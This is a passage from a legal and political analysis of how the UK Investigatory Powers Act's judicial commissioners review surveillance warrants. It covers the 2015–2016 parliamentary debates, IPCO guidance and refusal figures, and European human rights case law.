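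The two former judges then overseeing surveillance did not think review would be limited to the old Wednesbury test. Lord Judge, the Chief Surveillance Commissioner, said that Wednesbury used to mean that "only an idiot could have reached this decision", but that judicial review had moved on. Sir Stanley Burnton, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, told the committee to "forget about Wednesbury unreasonableness in this context", because the bill itself used the European tests of necessity and proportionality. Hickman had reached the same conclusion from the case law, though Ryder warned that the judge would still be bound by the minister's view of the facts.

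This evidence deserves some weight, since both men knew how senior judges think and had done similar work. It shows that Article 19 was probably too pessimistic about Wednesbury. But in the passages the committee relied on, neither man said how much a commissioner should defer to the minister on proportionality.

The Home Office gave two descriptions of its clause. Paul Lincoln, a senior official, said the judges would apply "exactly the same tests" as the Secretary of State, looking at whether the action was rational, lawful, necessary and proportionate. May said that judges "are not re-taking the decision" and would look at whether the original decision was flawed. These statements are compatible if a decision counts as flawed whenever the judge himself finds it disproportionate, but they conflict if he has to find some further mistake, and May did not say which she meant.

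The Home Secretary said she liked the wording because judicial review principles would give judges "a degree of flexibility" in how they approached a case, depending on its impact on the individual. The committee concluded in a single sentence that it was satisfied with the wording for the same reason.

Flexibility is a weak reason for preferring review to a fresh decision, because a judge making a fresh decision can also spend ten minutes on a simple application and a day on a difficult one. Judicial review adds the freedom to choose how far to trust the minister, but that freedom is useful only if judges share some idea of when to use it. The committee offered no guidance on this. It had heard one group of witnesses say the test was too weak and another say it was strong, and it approved the wording without deciding which group was right.

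### A case with only one side

The joint committee also heard that judicial review normally depends on an opponent who challenges the decision and tells the judge what is wrong with it. Ryder pointed out that a commissioner would have "no one putting forward the argument" against the warrant. Forsyth, who had noted that a suspect can't have a hearing, said the bill had discarded "a whole slice of judicial review principles". The News Media Association, which represents newspapers, added that an agency could contest a refusal, while a journalist whose sources were at stake would never learn there was anything to contest.

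A judge hears only one side, and doesn't know what the suspect would have said, whether he reviews the minister's decision or decides afresh. Critics of the clause used this limitation as an argument against judicial review alone. In one respect a judge who decides afresh is in a worse position, because he has to replace the minister's answer with his own on the same incomplete file.

Still, the lack of an opposing party does more harm under a deferential standard. On review, the judge approves the decision unless he finds something wrong with it, and in an ordinary case the challenger's lawyers find most of the flaws. Without them, the judge will approve a flawed decision unless he spots the flaw himself. A judge who has to be satisfied for himself can refuse simply because the application doesn't persuade him, without first identifying the minister's mistake.

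Hickman, the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law and Amnesty International suggested letting lawyers argue against warrants before the commissioners, which would have been a more direct remedy. Hickman thought these advocates could show where a request went too far or lacked support. The committee described the suggestion but did not address it in its conclusion on judicial review. An advocate would have helped under either standard, so Parliament could have adopted the idea without settling the argument about deference.

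### Labour tries to make judges "determine"

The government kept the judicial review test when it introduced the bill in March 2016. One demand made in the first main debate was that commissioners should not have to confine themselves to judicial review principles, according to Dawson's House of Commons Library paper, *Investigatory Powers Bill*.

Witnesses to the Commons bill committee were still divided. Anderson said the test was more than a rubber stamp or a check on rationality or process, according to Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2016). He said it should involve "a proper look" at necessity and proportionality where needed. He assumed judges would see all the evidence the minister had seen, and believed he had received a private assurance about this.

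Sara Ogilvie, of the civil liberties group Liberty, was not reassured. She accepted that commissioners would consider necessity and proportionality to some extent, but said that courts apply lighter scrutiny when a decision does not restrict someone's physical liberty, and lighter still when it concerns national security. Most of the warrants that worried Liberty would meet both conditions. Ogilvie said that if the Home Secretary wanted to promise something stronger, she should put it in the legislation. This was a fair request, because a private assurance to Anderson would not bind a later Home Secretary, and commissioners would look to the Act to learn their powers.

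Keir Starmer, who led for Labour in the committee, proposed the same amendments to each clause on the approval of warrants. TheyWorkForYou's *Approval of warrants by Judicial Commissioners* (2016) records him moving them on 21 April for a clause on bulk warrants. They would have replaced the instruction to "review the Secretary of State's conclusions" with "determine" and deleted the reference to judicial review, so the judge would have had to decide whether the warrant was necessary and proportionate.

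Under the amendment, a commissioner would have decided only those two questions afresh and could not have refused a lawful warrant because he preferred another plan. The amendment was therefore closer to strict proportionality review than to full merits review, although ministers spoke as if the judge would make the whole decision.

Another amendment in the group would have kept judicial review but barred a commissioner from approving a warrant unless he was satisfied that there were "reasonable grounds for believing" it necessary and proportionate. Its supporters wanted him to look at the underlying facts as well as the process. The proposal was modest, because he could still have had to approve a warrant he thought too broad. In the case of the fourteen engineers, a commissioner might have thought that covering four would be enough, but he would have had to approve the warrant if he accepted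 that MI5 had reasonable grounds for wanting to cover the whole group.

John Hayes, the security minister, did not argue the point again but said the two sides might still reach "a synthesis", which would then apply across the bill. Starmer withdrew his amendment, and the committee passed the clause unchanged by nine votes to two.

### The compromise of June 2016

Labour had some bargaining power. Burnham had written to May with seven areas of concern, including the test for commissioners. He warned her that unless the government made significant concessions, Labour would not help it pass the bill by its December deadline.

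The shift came on 6 June, when the whole Commons debated the bill. Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2016) for that day lists the alternatives. Starmer had proposed his "determine" amendments again. Another amendment would have made commissioners subject each decision to "close scrutiny", to ensure that its aim was important enough to justify limiting a human right. Many others would have removed the Secretary of State from the ordinary procedure and had judicial commissioners issue warrants.

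One proposal came close to Anderson's scheme. The minister would have certified warrants about defence or foreign policy, and a commissioner would then have decided whether they were necessary and proportionate. The proposal would also have let a special advocate, if one had been appointed, ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider an approval, which nobody can do under section 23.

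On the day of the debate, the government proposed its own amendment, which became subsection (2)(b). The amendment kept judicial review and required judges to consider necessity and proportionality carefully enough to comply with the new privacy clause. Labour supported it.

Burnham said Labour had always believed that the judge must be able to consider the substance of the Home Secretary's decision as well as the process, making it "a double lock, not a rubber stamp". Under the revised test, commissioners would have to take account of their privacy duties, ask whether the state could get the same result by other means, and consider the public interest. He said this test was clearer than the original and would require much closer scrutiny. He called it "a real double lock" and a real victory for the opposition.

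Starmer's explanation was more lawyerly. Some MPs wanted judges to retake the decision and others wanted them to review it. He said the amendment took "a third route" by keeping review but confining it to the stricter end of the judicial review principles (Parallel Parliament also reproduces the passage). He relied mainly on the first item in the privacy clause, which would require a commissioner to ask whether less intrusive means would be enough. That was a much stricter test than whether any reasonable minister could have issued the warrant.

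He was right that the change mattered, because the commissioner now had privacy duties of his own. But a duty to take care doesn't limit him to the stricter forms of review. The rival amendment contained the phrase "close scrutiny", and the government chose different language. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, was harsher, saying in *Investigatory Powers Bill Report stage and Third Reading* that the privacy clause on which these duties depended "only pays lip service to privacy". That goes too far, since commissioners have to follow the clause in each case, though they need only "have regard" to privacy.

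The government defended the same text on nearly opposite grounds. Robert Buckland, the Solicitor General, praised its flexibility. Judges could examine a decision in detail where appropriate, but would not have to carry out "forensic scrutiny of even the most straightforward warrants", which he said was unnecessary and would threaten the agencies' "operational agility". The amendment was easy to agree on because its wording was compatible both with Buckland's account and with that of Starmer, who thought he had secured strict review.

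### Would a fresh decision waste time?

Buckland's worry about agility was partly about duplicating work. Reid had put it more bluntly in March. He did not object to a judge in principle, provided the accountable minister decided first, but he feared that judicial oversight might become "co-decision", which could be an obstacle in a hostage case, for example.

The hostage case is the easiest to deal with because the bill already had a separate procedure for urgent warrants, as Reid acknowledged when he said that it made allowances. For other warrants, most of the extra time goes on reading the file, which a reviewing judge also has to do. A fresh decision takes much longer only when the judge has doubts, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

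Figures from David Davis, a Conservative MP who had often criticised the government on civil liberties, support the same conclusion. He told the Commons on 6 June that the Home Secretary dealt with about 2,500 warrants a year, or ten a day. He doubted that even an hour on each would be enough, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange. Starmer replied that commissioners would take the time they needed and would not have to fit warrants around a Secretary of State's other duties.

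If both of them were right, under the bill a judge who had time to consider a warrant would defer to a minister who had little. The minister does have help from officials, who have usually spent far longer on the case than either the minister or the judge will. Reid described a warrant as a judgment "based on other people's judgment", which in turn often rested on fragmentary evidence. A commissioner who defers to the minister is therefore largely deferring to the agency that wants the warrant, and the argument from democratic accountability doesn't justify deferring to the agency.

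Clarke and Reid also said that they called in officials and questioned them when they had doubts, and that they had both refused warrants. This safeguard makes some deference reasonable, because a minister who has questioned the officials knows something that the judge doesn't.

### Legal certainty and missing reasons

Davis also objected that the law should be certain and should not change with the judge who applies it. Lord Judge, whose earlier evidence had helped to reassure the joint committee about Wednesbury, had by then become less comfortable with the clause. Starmer reported that when he asked him about it in the bill committee, Lord Judge was concerned that the reference to judicial review did not make clear enough to judges which test they were to apply.

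Starmer said the amendment had made the test "crystal clear", and Buckland agreed that the outcome would now depend on the facts and not on "the personality of commissioners". The amendment did clarify what a commissioner had to consider, but not the test for when he should refuse, which had been Lord Judge's concern. Two commissioners could consider the same less intrusive alternative with equal care, agree that it would probably work, and still reach different decisions because one of them gave more weight to the minister's preference.

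"Determine" would have been clearer, because judges would have known that they were supposed to act on their own judgment. It would not have made decisions more predictable, since two judges can also disagree about what is necessary.

Joanna Cherry, a barrister who led for the Scottish National Party, pointed out that in judicial review a judge examines the reasons for a decision, and the bill did not require the Secretary of State to give any. "How can there be judicial review when no reasons are given?" she asked. Starmer conceded that this made the task harder, but the commissioner would have the decision and the material the minister had seen, and the privacy duties would require him to look at that material. If commissioners found they needed more help, they could say so later.

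The objection is stronger than Starmer allowed. Suppose the minister doubted whether a warrant needed to cover a suspect's brother, called in the officials, and was satisfied by what they told her. If nobody writes this down, the commissioner can't tell whether her reason was good, bad or irrelevant. He can assume that she accepted everything in the application, which would usually be generous to her. Or he can ask whether the application justifies the warrant, but that is very like deciding for himself. The lack of recorded reasons therefore makes it difficult to review her decision faithfully, though some commissioners may err towards generosity and others towards a fresh decision.

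### The "1.5, or 1.4 lock"

The Lords debated the subject again on 13 July, when they considered a group of amendments that would have let commissioners make their own decisions. One of these, Amendment 41, would have removed the requirement to apply judicial review principles. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had sat on the joint committee, spoke for it (Parallel Parliament, *Investigatory Powers Bill Debate*, 2016).

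Lord Strasburger argued that any rule about how someone makes a decision must constrain that person. The bill constrained the judge but not the Secretary of State, he said, so the judge contributed less. He called the result "a 1.5, or 1.4 lock", because in a true double lock both would consider the application in identical ways. He also thought May's argument about flexibility was backwards, because he could not see how a constraint would give the judge more freedom.

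Lord Strasburger exaggerated the minister's freedom, since she too must find the warrant necessary and proportionate and have regard to privacy. But she can turn down a lawful application because she thinks the operation unwise, and a commissioner who also thinks it unwise cannot refuse it for that reason. He was therefore right that the judge's veto is narrower than the phrase "double lock" suggests. His remedy went further than Starmer's. If the judge considered applications in the same way as the minister, the judge could also refuse them for reasons of policy, which many people who wanted stricter judges would not have wanted.

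Lord Tebbit, a Conservative former minister, said that in his day a minister knew he would be judged on whether he had exceeded his powers, broken the law, or done something that no reasonable person would do. Now, he said, a minister would have to guess what the lawyers reviewing him were thinking. They would conclude that their own decision would have been better, then leave him to take responsibility. He complained that judges were taking more and more decisions that belonged to the executive. Lord Phillips of Worth Matravers, a former President of the Supreme Court, replied that this was "precisely what this amendment is seeking to do".

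Lord Lester, a human rights barrister from Lord Strasburger's own party, tried to reassure Lord Tebbit by defending judicial review. He said that judges took great care not to decide the merits of cases that belonged to ministers, and that he knew of no case in which they had usurped the executive. He thought the existing principles were flexible enough to prevent abuse. This answered Lord Tebbit effectively, but it would not have reassured Lord Strasburger, who wanted the commissioners to decide the merits.

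Lord Murphy had chaired the joint committee, which had declared itself satisfied with the clause's wording five months before, but he was still not sure what it meant. He remembered a New Zealand judge telling the committee about his work with the minister there, and had the impression that the two looked at a warrant "with the same eyes". He asked the government to make clear whether a British commissioner would do the same or would look at it "simply as a judge".

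Lord Keen replied by comparing the minister's decision and the judge's review to the two locks on his front door, which "work differently but they are equally effective". He argued that the amendments would confuse the roles of the executive and the judiciary and weaken democratic accountability. In his view, a minister who answers to Parliament should decide whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judge should carefully review her decision.

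Two checks that work differently are useful if they catch different errors. A judge is better than a minister at noticing that an application misreads the statute, and a minister is better at judging whether an operation will upset an ally. For errors like these, Lord Keen's picture of two different locks is persuasive, and it gives a better reason for review than flexibility does. It is less persuasive when the minister has overestimated the need for a warrant, because both checks are supposed to catch that error. If the judge defers whenever the minister had a plausible reason for approving the warrant, the second check adds little.

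One amendment would have required the commissioner to consider the Secretary of State's reasons. Lord Keen said it rested on a misunderstanding, because she would not give any. She would read a detailed application and, if she agreed, confirm that she personally considered the warrant necessary and proportionate. The commissioner would review her decision on the same evidence and refuse approval if he thought the application was "not a sufficient basis for the decision".

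That is a more demanding test than Lord Tebbit's third question, and a judge could apply it quite strictly. It also leaves Lord Pannick's question open, because Lord Keen did not say whether the evidence had to be sufficient in the commissioner's own opinion or only for a reasonable minister. Parliament kept the reference to judicial review when it enacted the clause, and the first commissioners had to work out the answer themselves.

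## How do the commissioners apply the test in practice?

In 2015, Lord Pannick asked whether a judge could stop a warrant simply because he thought it unnecessary. The commissioners answered in March 2018, more than three months before they received the first interception warrants under the Act. They said they would judge necessity and proportionality for themselves but give ministers wide latitude on national security and foreign policy. It is hard to tell how often that latitude determines the outcome, because commissioners don't have to explain their approvals and refuse very few warrants.

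### The 2018 notice

In IPCO's *Advisory Notice 1/2018* (2018), a guide for public authorities and the public, Sir Adrian Fulford, the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, explained how the commissioners apply the test. A Computer Weekly story from the following week, *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants*, describes the notice in detail.

Commissioners would go beyond the Wednesbury test, working through the privacy considerations in section 2 of the Act and then the four Bank Mellat questions on proportionality. The Bank Mellat questions are more demanding because a commissioner must answer them but need only have regard to the section 2 considerations.

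Fulford balanced this by conceding that commissioners would give the Secretary of State "a very wide margin of judgment" on whether surveillance is a legitimate way to pursue a foreign policy or national security aim. This is close to the standard that the Supreme Court reached in Shvidler seven years later.

How strict the test is depends on what counts as a national security matter. In the case of the fourteen engineers, the Home Secretary plainly gets the margin on whether a foreign state's interest in drone guidance is worth investigating. Whether MI5 needs to listen to ten people who never opened the designs is harder to classify. One commissioner might treat that as part of the same security assessment and approve the warrant. Another might treat it as an ordinary question about less intrusive means and refuse, and both could claim to be following the notice. The difficulty is smaller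 in a police case against a drugs gang, which doesn't involve foreign policy or national security.

Scrutiny would also vary with how familiar the request was. Fulford expected most applications to be routine or renewals, which would need less information and thought, while novel or controversial techniques would be examined more closely. This is a sensible use of a judge's time, but less obviously so for renewals. When an agency first applies, it can only predict what the surveillance will produce. At renewal the commissioner can compare that prediction with the result, which he has few other chances to do.

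IPCO's *Advisory Notice on the Approval of Warrants, Authorisations and Notices* (2018) states that IPCO agreed the text after long discussions with the commissioners and would keep it under review, but that it does not bind them in their judicial function. A commissioner who reads section 23 more strictly, or more deferentially, is free to act on his own reading. David Davis had complained that the law should not change with the judge who applies it, and an agreed guide makes that less likely but still possible.

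Commentators welcomed the notice. David Anderson told Computer Weekly that IPCO had "planted a flag on the government's lawn", and that if the authorities felt a little uncomfortable, the new commissioner was doing his job. Graham Smith, an internet lawyer at Bird & Bird, read the notice as a promise to examine the substance of each warrant instead of asking whether it fell within a range of reasonable decisions. They were right about Wednesbury, but they were reacting within days to a statement of intent, and neither of them addressed the very wide margin in the remarks the magazine printed.

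### What the government accepted in court

Ministers had never told Parliament clearly whose view of proportionality would prevail. Their lawyers were clearer in 2019, when Liberty asked the High Court to declare the Act's bulk powers incompatible with human rights. Singh and Holgate (2019) recorded in *Liberty v SSHD & SSFCA* that both sides agreed the principles of judicial review cover the legality of interfering with a Convention right. A commissioner must therefore consider "for himself or herself" whether the interference is proportionate. Hickman had argued this when the bill was in draft.

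Sir James Eadie, for the government, added that the agencies' experience and opinion should still carry appropriate weight. Liberty, led by the barrister Martin Chamberlain, accepted that this was the normal approach in such cases. Chamberlain had warned the joint committee that the bill did not guarantee strict review.

The passage carries less authority than Shvidler because the parties agreed, so the two judges did not have to choose between rival readings. The government also had an interest in describing a strong commissioner, since it was defending the Act by pointing to its safeguards, whereas in Parliament it had been defending the minister's role. Even so, a minister would now find it awkward to argue that a commissioner had exceeded his powers by deciding proportionality for himself.

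Singh and Holgate also noted that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a public authority under the Human Rights Act. A commissioner who approves a disproportionate warrant may therefore be breaking the law himself, whatever he thinks of the minister's reasoning, unless a statute leaves him no choice.

### Help for a judge who hears only one side

A commissioner reaching his own view needs a way to test what the agency tells him. Hickman and others had wanted lawyers to argue against warrants. IPCO instead has a standing counsel, an independent barrister whom commissioners can ask for legal advice. Anderson thought commissioners might sometimes hear argument from both counsel and the agency, especially on warrants that cover large numbers of people, and he compared this with the contested hearings that some warrants get in the United States and Canada. In its report on 2017, IPCO described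 a more modest arrangement in which a small legal team gives the advice and standing counsel supports it. Advising a commissioner on the law is a different job from arguing against the application.

Commissioners can also turn to the Technology Advisory Panel, a small group of experts from universities, government and industry that the Act requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to maintain. One of its two statutory tasks is to advise on ways of using surveillance powers with less interference with privacy. This advice could be very valuable when commissioners consider less intrusive means, because otherwise only the officials asking for the wider technique would know whether a narrower one would work. According to IPCO, the panel helped commissioners consider the first technical capability notices in 2018. Its members also join inspections of the agencies and the police.

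The commissioners train before they start, and IPCO holds quarterly meetings for them on current threats, technology and law. They have also encouraged the agencies to brief them well before submitting anything novel or contentious, which IPCO said was working well in 2018. A judge with several years of this experience is better placed than most to assess an agency's forecasts, which weakens one of the two usual reasons for deferring. However, he learns much of this from the bodies whose requests he reviews, which may make him more trusting of them.

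The commissioners' review is much less useful if the file leaves something out. The notice requires applicants to disclose weaknesses, including any credible evidence that the target is not a legitimate subject of interest. They must also point out where the law is unclear or where they rely on a novel reading of it. IPCO's inspectors visit the same agencies afterwards and can tell the commissioners what they find. Computer Weekly expected this to deter agencies from withholding awkward details.

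Agencies have not always been so candid. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026), published in July, examines how MI5 came to give false evidence about an agent known as X to that court and to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. MI5 gave this evidence in litigation, not in a warrant application, so the report does not show that warrant files are misleading. But the BBC and a claimant called Beth were parties to those cases and could challenge MI5's evidence, while a commissioner has no such party to challenge what MI5 tells him.

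In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to certain Foreign Office assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner challenged the decision, and the government released the papers in September 2024. The dispute arose from oversight of covert powers generally, but it also matters for approvals, because deference is hard to defend when judges haven't seen everything the minister saw. Anderson had told MPs he was confident that they would see it all.

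### How often do commissioners refuse?

British authorities obtained 363,656 warrants and authorisations in 2024. About 95% were for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where, but not usually what they said. Commissioners rarely see those requests. The figures relevant to section 23 and similar provisions are much smaller, and IPCO breaks them down by type.

| Decisions in 2024 | Considered by a commissioner | Approved | Refused |
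|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference (hacking) | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
| Examining material already collected in bulk | 209 | 209 | 0 |
| Bulk interception, hacking and communications data | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 158 | 1 |
| **All these warrants** | **6,543** | **6,533** | **10** |
| Requests to keep legally privileged material | 144 | 141 | 3 |

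Commissioners refused about one warrant in 650. They asked applicants for further information in 93 cases, roughly seven for every refusal. In most of these cases, the commissioner approved the application after the applicant supplied enough information or revised it. IPCO had said in its report on 2018 that commissioners "occasionally" asked for more information. Refusals were also few in 2023 and, according to IPCO, in the years before that.

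Eight of the ten refusals concerned hacking. Commissioners may defer less when a chief constable issued the warrant, but eight cases are too few to establish this, and the table does not show who issued these warrants.

A commissioner can review an urgent warrant only after it has been issued. Of the hacking warrants that took effect in 2024, 565, or nearly one in five, were urgent, as were 264 of the interception warrants. Ministers also issued 528 warrants under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 for interference with property and for acts abroad. No commissioner has to approve these warrants.

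The figures also give a rough idea of how much time a commissioner has for each warrant. In October 2024 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reduced the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and the days each works from 90 a year to 80, which IPCO said would not affect the service for authorisations. Together they now work 1,040 days a year. At the 2024 volume, each would have to deal with about six of these warrants per working day, even if they did nothing else. That is fewer than the ten a day that Davis attributed to the Home Secretary. It probably leaves an hour or so for each file, which is enough to read a clear application closely but not to investigate many doubtful ones.

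### Careful applications or weak review?

In *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, IPCO took the small number of refusals as a sign that authorities prepare their applications carefully and that commissioners are rigorous. The first inference is plausible, because an agency that knows a judge will read the file has a reason to drop its weakest requests, and lawyers, senior officials and a minister have usually examined a warrant before the judge does. If they do their work well, even a very strict judge will find little to refuse.

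A low refusal rate can't be evidence that a commissioner is rigorous, because one who approved every application would produce nearly the same figures. It isn't evidence that the commissioner is lax either.

IPCO's own work on communications data shows that a low refusal rate can wrongly suggest that officials approve almost anything. IPCO officials decide these requests themselves, with no minister's conclusion to review. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected only 65 requests outright, a far lower rate than the commissioners' one in 650. But they sent 29,129 back for more work, about one in eleven, and applicants withdrew another 8,558.

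Communications data requests are only loosely comparable to warrants, because they are usually less intrusive and no minister has reviewed them. Many were also returned over details such as dates. Still, about 30% of the reasons officials gave for returning requests concerned necessity or proportionality, and the most common single reason was a failure to show necessity.

Requests to keep legally privileged material, such as a suspect's conversation with her solicitor, offer another comparison. The agency asks a commissioner directly, so again there is no minister's decision to defer to. From 2018 to 2024, commissioners approved 853 of 872 such requests and did not approve the other 19, or about 2%. That is more than ten times the refusal rate for warrants in 2024. But judges are especially protective of legal privilege and might refuse more of these requests under any standard, so the difference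 may not be due to deference.

IPCO could start to improve the data on warrants by publishing how many of the 93 queries ended with an explanation from the agency, how many with a narrower warrant, and how many with a withdrawal. If commissioners often asked why a smaller group would not do, and agencies then cut the list of targets, review would be having an effect that does not show up in the refusal figures. It would have no such effect if commissioners mostly asked about dates and missing paragraphs. In either case, queries affected at most one or two warrants in a hundred.

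It would also help to know what happens after a refusal. An agency might come back with a warrant for four people instead of fourteen, or with the same warrant and a better explanation. Resubmitting the same warrant is not necessarily a failure, since the new explanation may be a good one, but only the narrower warrant shows that the commissioner reduced the intrusion. Public authorities already report some of the relevant numbers in a return, including how many interception applications a Secretary of State refused and how often a minister took a commissioner's refusal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, but the 2024 table of decisions includes neither.

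The hardest effect to measure is agencies holding back doubtful requests because they expect a refusal. The number of interception warrants shows no sign of a large effect. There were 2,795 in 2014, when ministers decided alone, and 3,058 in 2024, with a peak of 4,574 in between. But threats and technology changed over the same decade, and the number might have risen further without the double lock. A more direct check would be to have a second judge decide a sample of approved files afresh, without being told the first result.

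### Disagreements that became public

The best-documented refusals concerned "thematic" warrants, which cover a group or an investigation instead of one named person. An agency may use one against a suspected terrorist cell when it does not know who all the members are. Commissioners paid close attention to these warrants from the start. IPCO reported that in 2018 they focused on whether the application had well-defined limits and whether its scope was foreseeable.

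In 2019 the commissioners refused a number of thematic hacking applications from several police and other law enforcement bodies. They wanted the legal documents to be correct and consistent across forces, and generally did not think that the forces had misused the power or that the operations were unnecessary. One concern was that some applications described the targets only in general terms. Such vagueness is a real defect, since a judge can't assess an intrusion without knowing whom it will affect. But a commissioner could have refused these applications under any of the standards, including Wednesbury. None of the refusals is reported as one where the issuer asked the right questions and gave a reasonable answer, but lost because the commissioner disagreed with it.

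The argument about thematic warrants then shifted from individual cases to how the Act should be interpreted. In 2023 IPCO reviewed how agencies and police forces were using these warrants, because they had been interpreting the Act's categories differently. It shared its findings with the Home Office in 2024 and was still waiting for further views when it completed its report in July 2025. What a category covers is a question of law, so a commissioner can refuse a warrant that he thinks falls outside it without waiting for the Home Office.

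In 2024 Parliament left section 23 unchanged but gave the commissioners more to approve. It put the intelligence agencies' access to datasets held by other organisations under the double lock. It also created a separate procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, under which commissioners approve both individual datasets and whole categories of them. Proportionality will be very hard to review when another organisation holds the dataset. As IPCO pointed out, an agency often knows little about a dataset it does not hold, so the commissioner may have to weigh an intrusion whose extent nobody can describe.

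Before the low-privacy procedure began, the agencies sent IPCO draft category applications, and IPCO raised concerns about how they had defined the categories. It also discussed at length a passage in the Home Office's draft code of practice, which suggested that the intended use of a dataset, such as building and testing machine learning models, could be relevant to whether people expect privacy in it. IPCO agreed that the use was relevant but thought that, depending on the model's purpose, it might increase the expectation of privacy rather than reduce it. Any such application, it wrote, would have to "satisfy a Judicial Commissioner that it has appropriate parameters". This wording suggests that the commissioner expects to be persuaded personally, which is much closer to Starmer's "determine" than to asking whether a reasonable minister could have said yes.

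## Does human rights law require more than deferential review?

The commissioners say in guidance that they judge proportionality for themselves, but a later Investigatory Powers Commissioner could withdraw that guidance. Human rights law could make their approach compulsory. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life and correspondence only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security. Under the Human Rights Act, judges and officials must read other statutes compatibly with that right as far as possible. "The principles of judicial review" can mean several things, so if article 8 rules out deferential review by a commissioner, judges and officials should read section 23 as requiring stricter review.

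The European Court of Human Rights decides what the Convention means. The Court requires more of an approver than the Wednesbury test does, but its judgments are a weak basis for merits review.

### What Russian judges did not check

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (December 2015), the European Court of Human Rights examined a system in which a judge had to authorise every interception. The police or security service had to submit a reasoned request, and the judge could ask for supporting material. The judge also had to give reasons for approving a request, which section 23 does not require of a British commissioner.

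The European Court of Human Rights held that whoever authorises surveillance must be "capable of verifying" that there is a reasonable suspicion against the person. Reasonable suspicion requires facts that point to a crime or to another ground for surveillance, such as a threat to national security. The approver must also decide whether the interception is necessary and proportionate, for example by checking whether less restrictive means would achieve the same aim.

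Russian judges could not do this properly because the law allowed the agencies to withhold anything about informers, undercover agents and police methods, which might be the whole basis for the suspicion. No statute required the judges to look for reasonable suspicion or to apply tests of necessity and proportionality. Russia's Constitutional Court had said that a judge should authorise an interception only if the agency persuaded him that it was lawful, necessary and justified. But the law did not clearly oblige the ordinary courts to follow this, and some did not.

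In practice, according to notes from several district courts, requests often arrived with no supporting material and the judges never asked for any. An agency only had to mention that it had information about a crime or a threat. Judges refused if the wrong person had signed the request, if it named no offence, or if the law did not allow interception for that offence.

The applicant's lawyers gave the European Court of Human Rights figures showing that in 2013 Russian courts refused about 6% of requests made under the criminal procedure code and 1% of those made under a separate law on covert operations, nearly 16,000 refusals in all. The applicant argued that so few refusals showed a lack of rigorous scrutiny. British commissioners refused about 0.15% of warrants in 2024, so by that measure they would look far laxer than the Russian judges. This is a good reason not to rely on refusal rates,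 because a court can refuse thousands of requests over signatures and missing details without testing the evidence. The Strasbourg judges read the figures together with the district courts' notes, which were much better evidence.

A British commissioner is in a stronger position than those Russian judges. He must consider necessity and proportionality, and he can ask for more information. After an urgent warrant he can order the agency to destroy what it collected, whereas a Russian judge could only decide whether to let an urgent interception continue beyond 48 hours. The Foreign Office's refusal in 2023 to show the Investigatory Powers Commissioner some of its assessments is harder to reconcile with Zakharov. If a minister relied on similar papers for a warrant but withheld them, the commissioner could not verify what she had concluded from them.

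### Why a careful minister was not enough

Under Zakharov, the approver need not be a judge if it is sufficiently independent of the executive. For years the Strasbourg court did not insist on independent approval in advance. In Kennedy, an earlier British case, it accepted a system in which ministers alone signed warrants, because an independent commissioner oversaw it and anyone who suspected surveillance could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

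Singh and Holgate relied on that more relaxed approach in the High Court in 2019, when Liberty objected that agencies could retain lawyers' communications with their clients without independent approval in advance. The judges accepted the government's submission that neither Strasbourg nor British case law set a general requirement for such approval for legally privileged material. They cited *Szabó and Vissy v Hungary*, among other cases, but only on whether an independent body must approve in advance, not on how much that body may defer.

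In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's most senior panel, went further for bulk interception, holding that a body independent of the executive must authorise it at the outset. The case concerned the law before the 2016 Act, when the Secretary of State decided alone.

Under the old procedure, more than one official inside the agency checked each application before it went to the minister. The application had to explain, as far as practicable, which other methods the agency had considered and why they would not do. The minister had to be satisfied that the interception was necessary and proportionate, and to consider whether the agency could reasonably get the information by less intrusive means. She made the decision afresh and did not have to defer to anyone. The Grand Chamber said that the agency's internal checks were "no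 doubt valuable", but that the system still lacked a fundamental safeguard because the minister was part of the executive.

In Russia a court gave the approval, and the system failed because of what the judges did not examine. Independence and a strict standard of review are therefore separate requirements, and a legislature can meet either without the other. The double lock clearly improved independence, but Parliament's choice of independent reviewers did not settle how strictly they should review a warrant.

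The Grand Chamber found other faults in the old law, mostly in how little the person approving a warrant was shown. Analysts used search terms, called selectors, to pick out messages from the intercepted traffic. An application did not have to describe even the categories of selector, so nobody could assess at that stage whether they were necessary and proportionate. The minister also issued a certificate describing the material analysts could examine, but some were as vague as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". A stricter standard of review would not have fixed these faults, because a judge cannot assess search terms that the application leaves out.

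British law had changed by the time of the judgment. In a press release, the European Court of Human Rights (2021) said that its findings related only to the earlier statute, passed in 2000. The court also described the 2016 Act in its judgment, writing that a commissioner must consider "for himself or herself" whether an interference is proportionate. The High Court had used almost the same words two years before, but had added that the agencies' experience should carry appropriate weight, a qualification that the Strasbourg judgment omits in that sentence. The omission has little significance, because the sentence only summarises British law and the Strasbourg court was not deciding whether commissioners review strictly enough.

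### What the English courts decided

The declaration of incompatibility that Liberty sought in 2019 would have left the statute in force but allowed ministers to amend it by a quicker procedure. Liberty mainly argued that the bulk powers were too broad and the safeguards against abuse too weak.

Its barrister, Martin Chamberlain, gave the example of a warrant to hack every computer in Birmingham and download people's private diaries. Singh and Holgate replied that the answer was the Act's combined safeguards, including the double lock and the commissioners' later inspections. They added that if such a warrant ever appeared, a court or tribunal could consider whether the government had broken the law. They dismissed the challenge.

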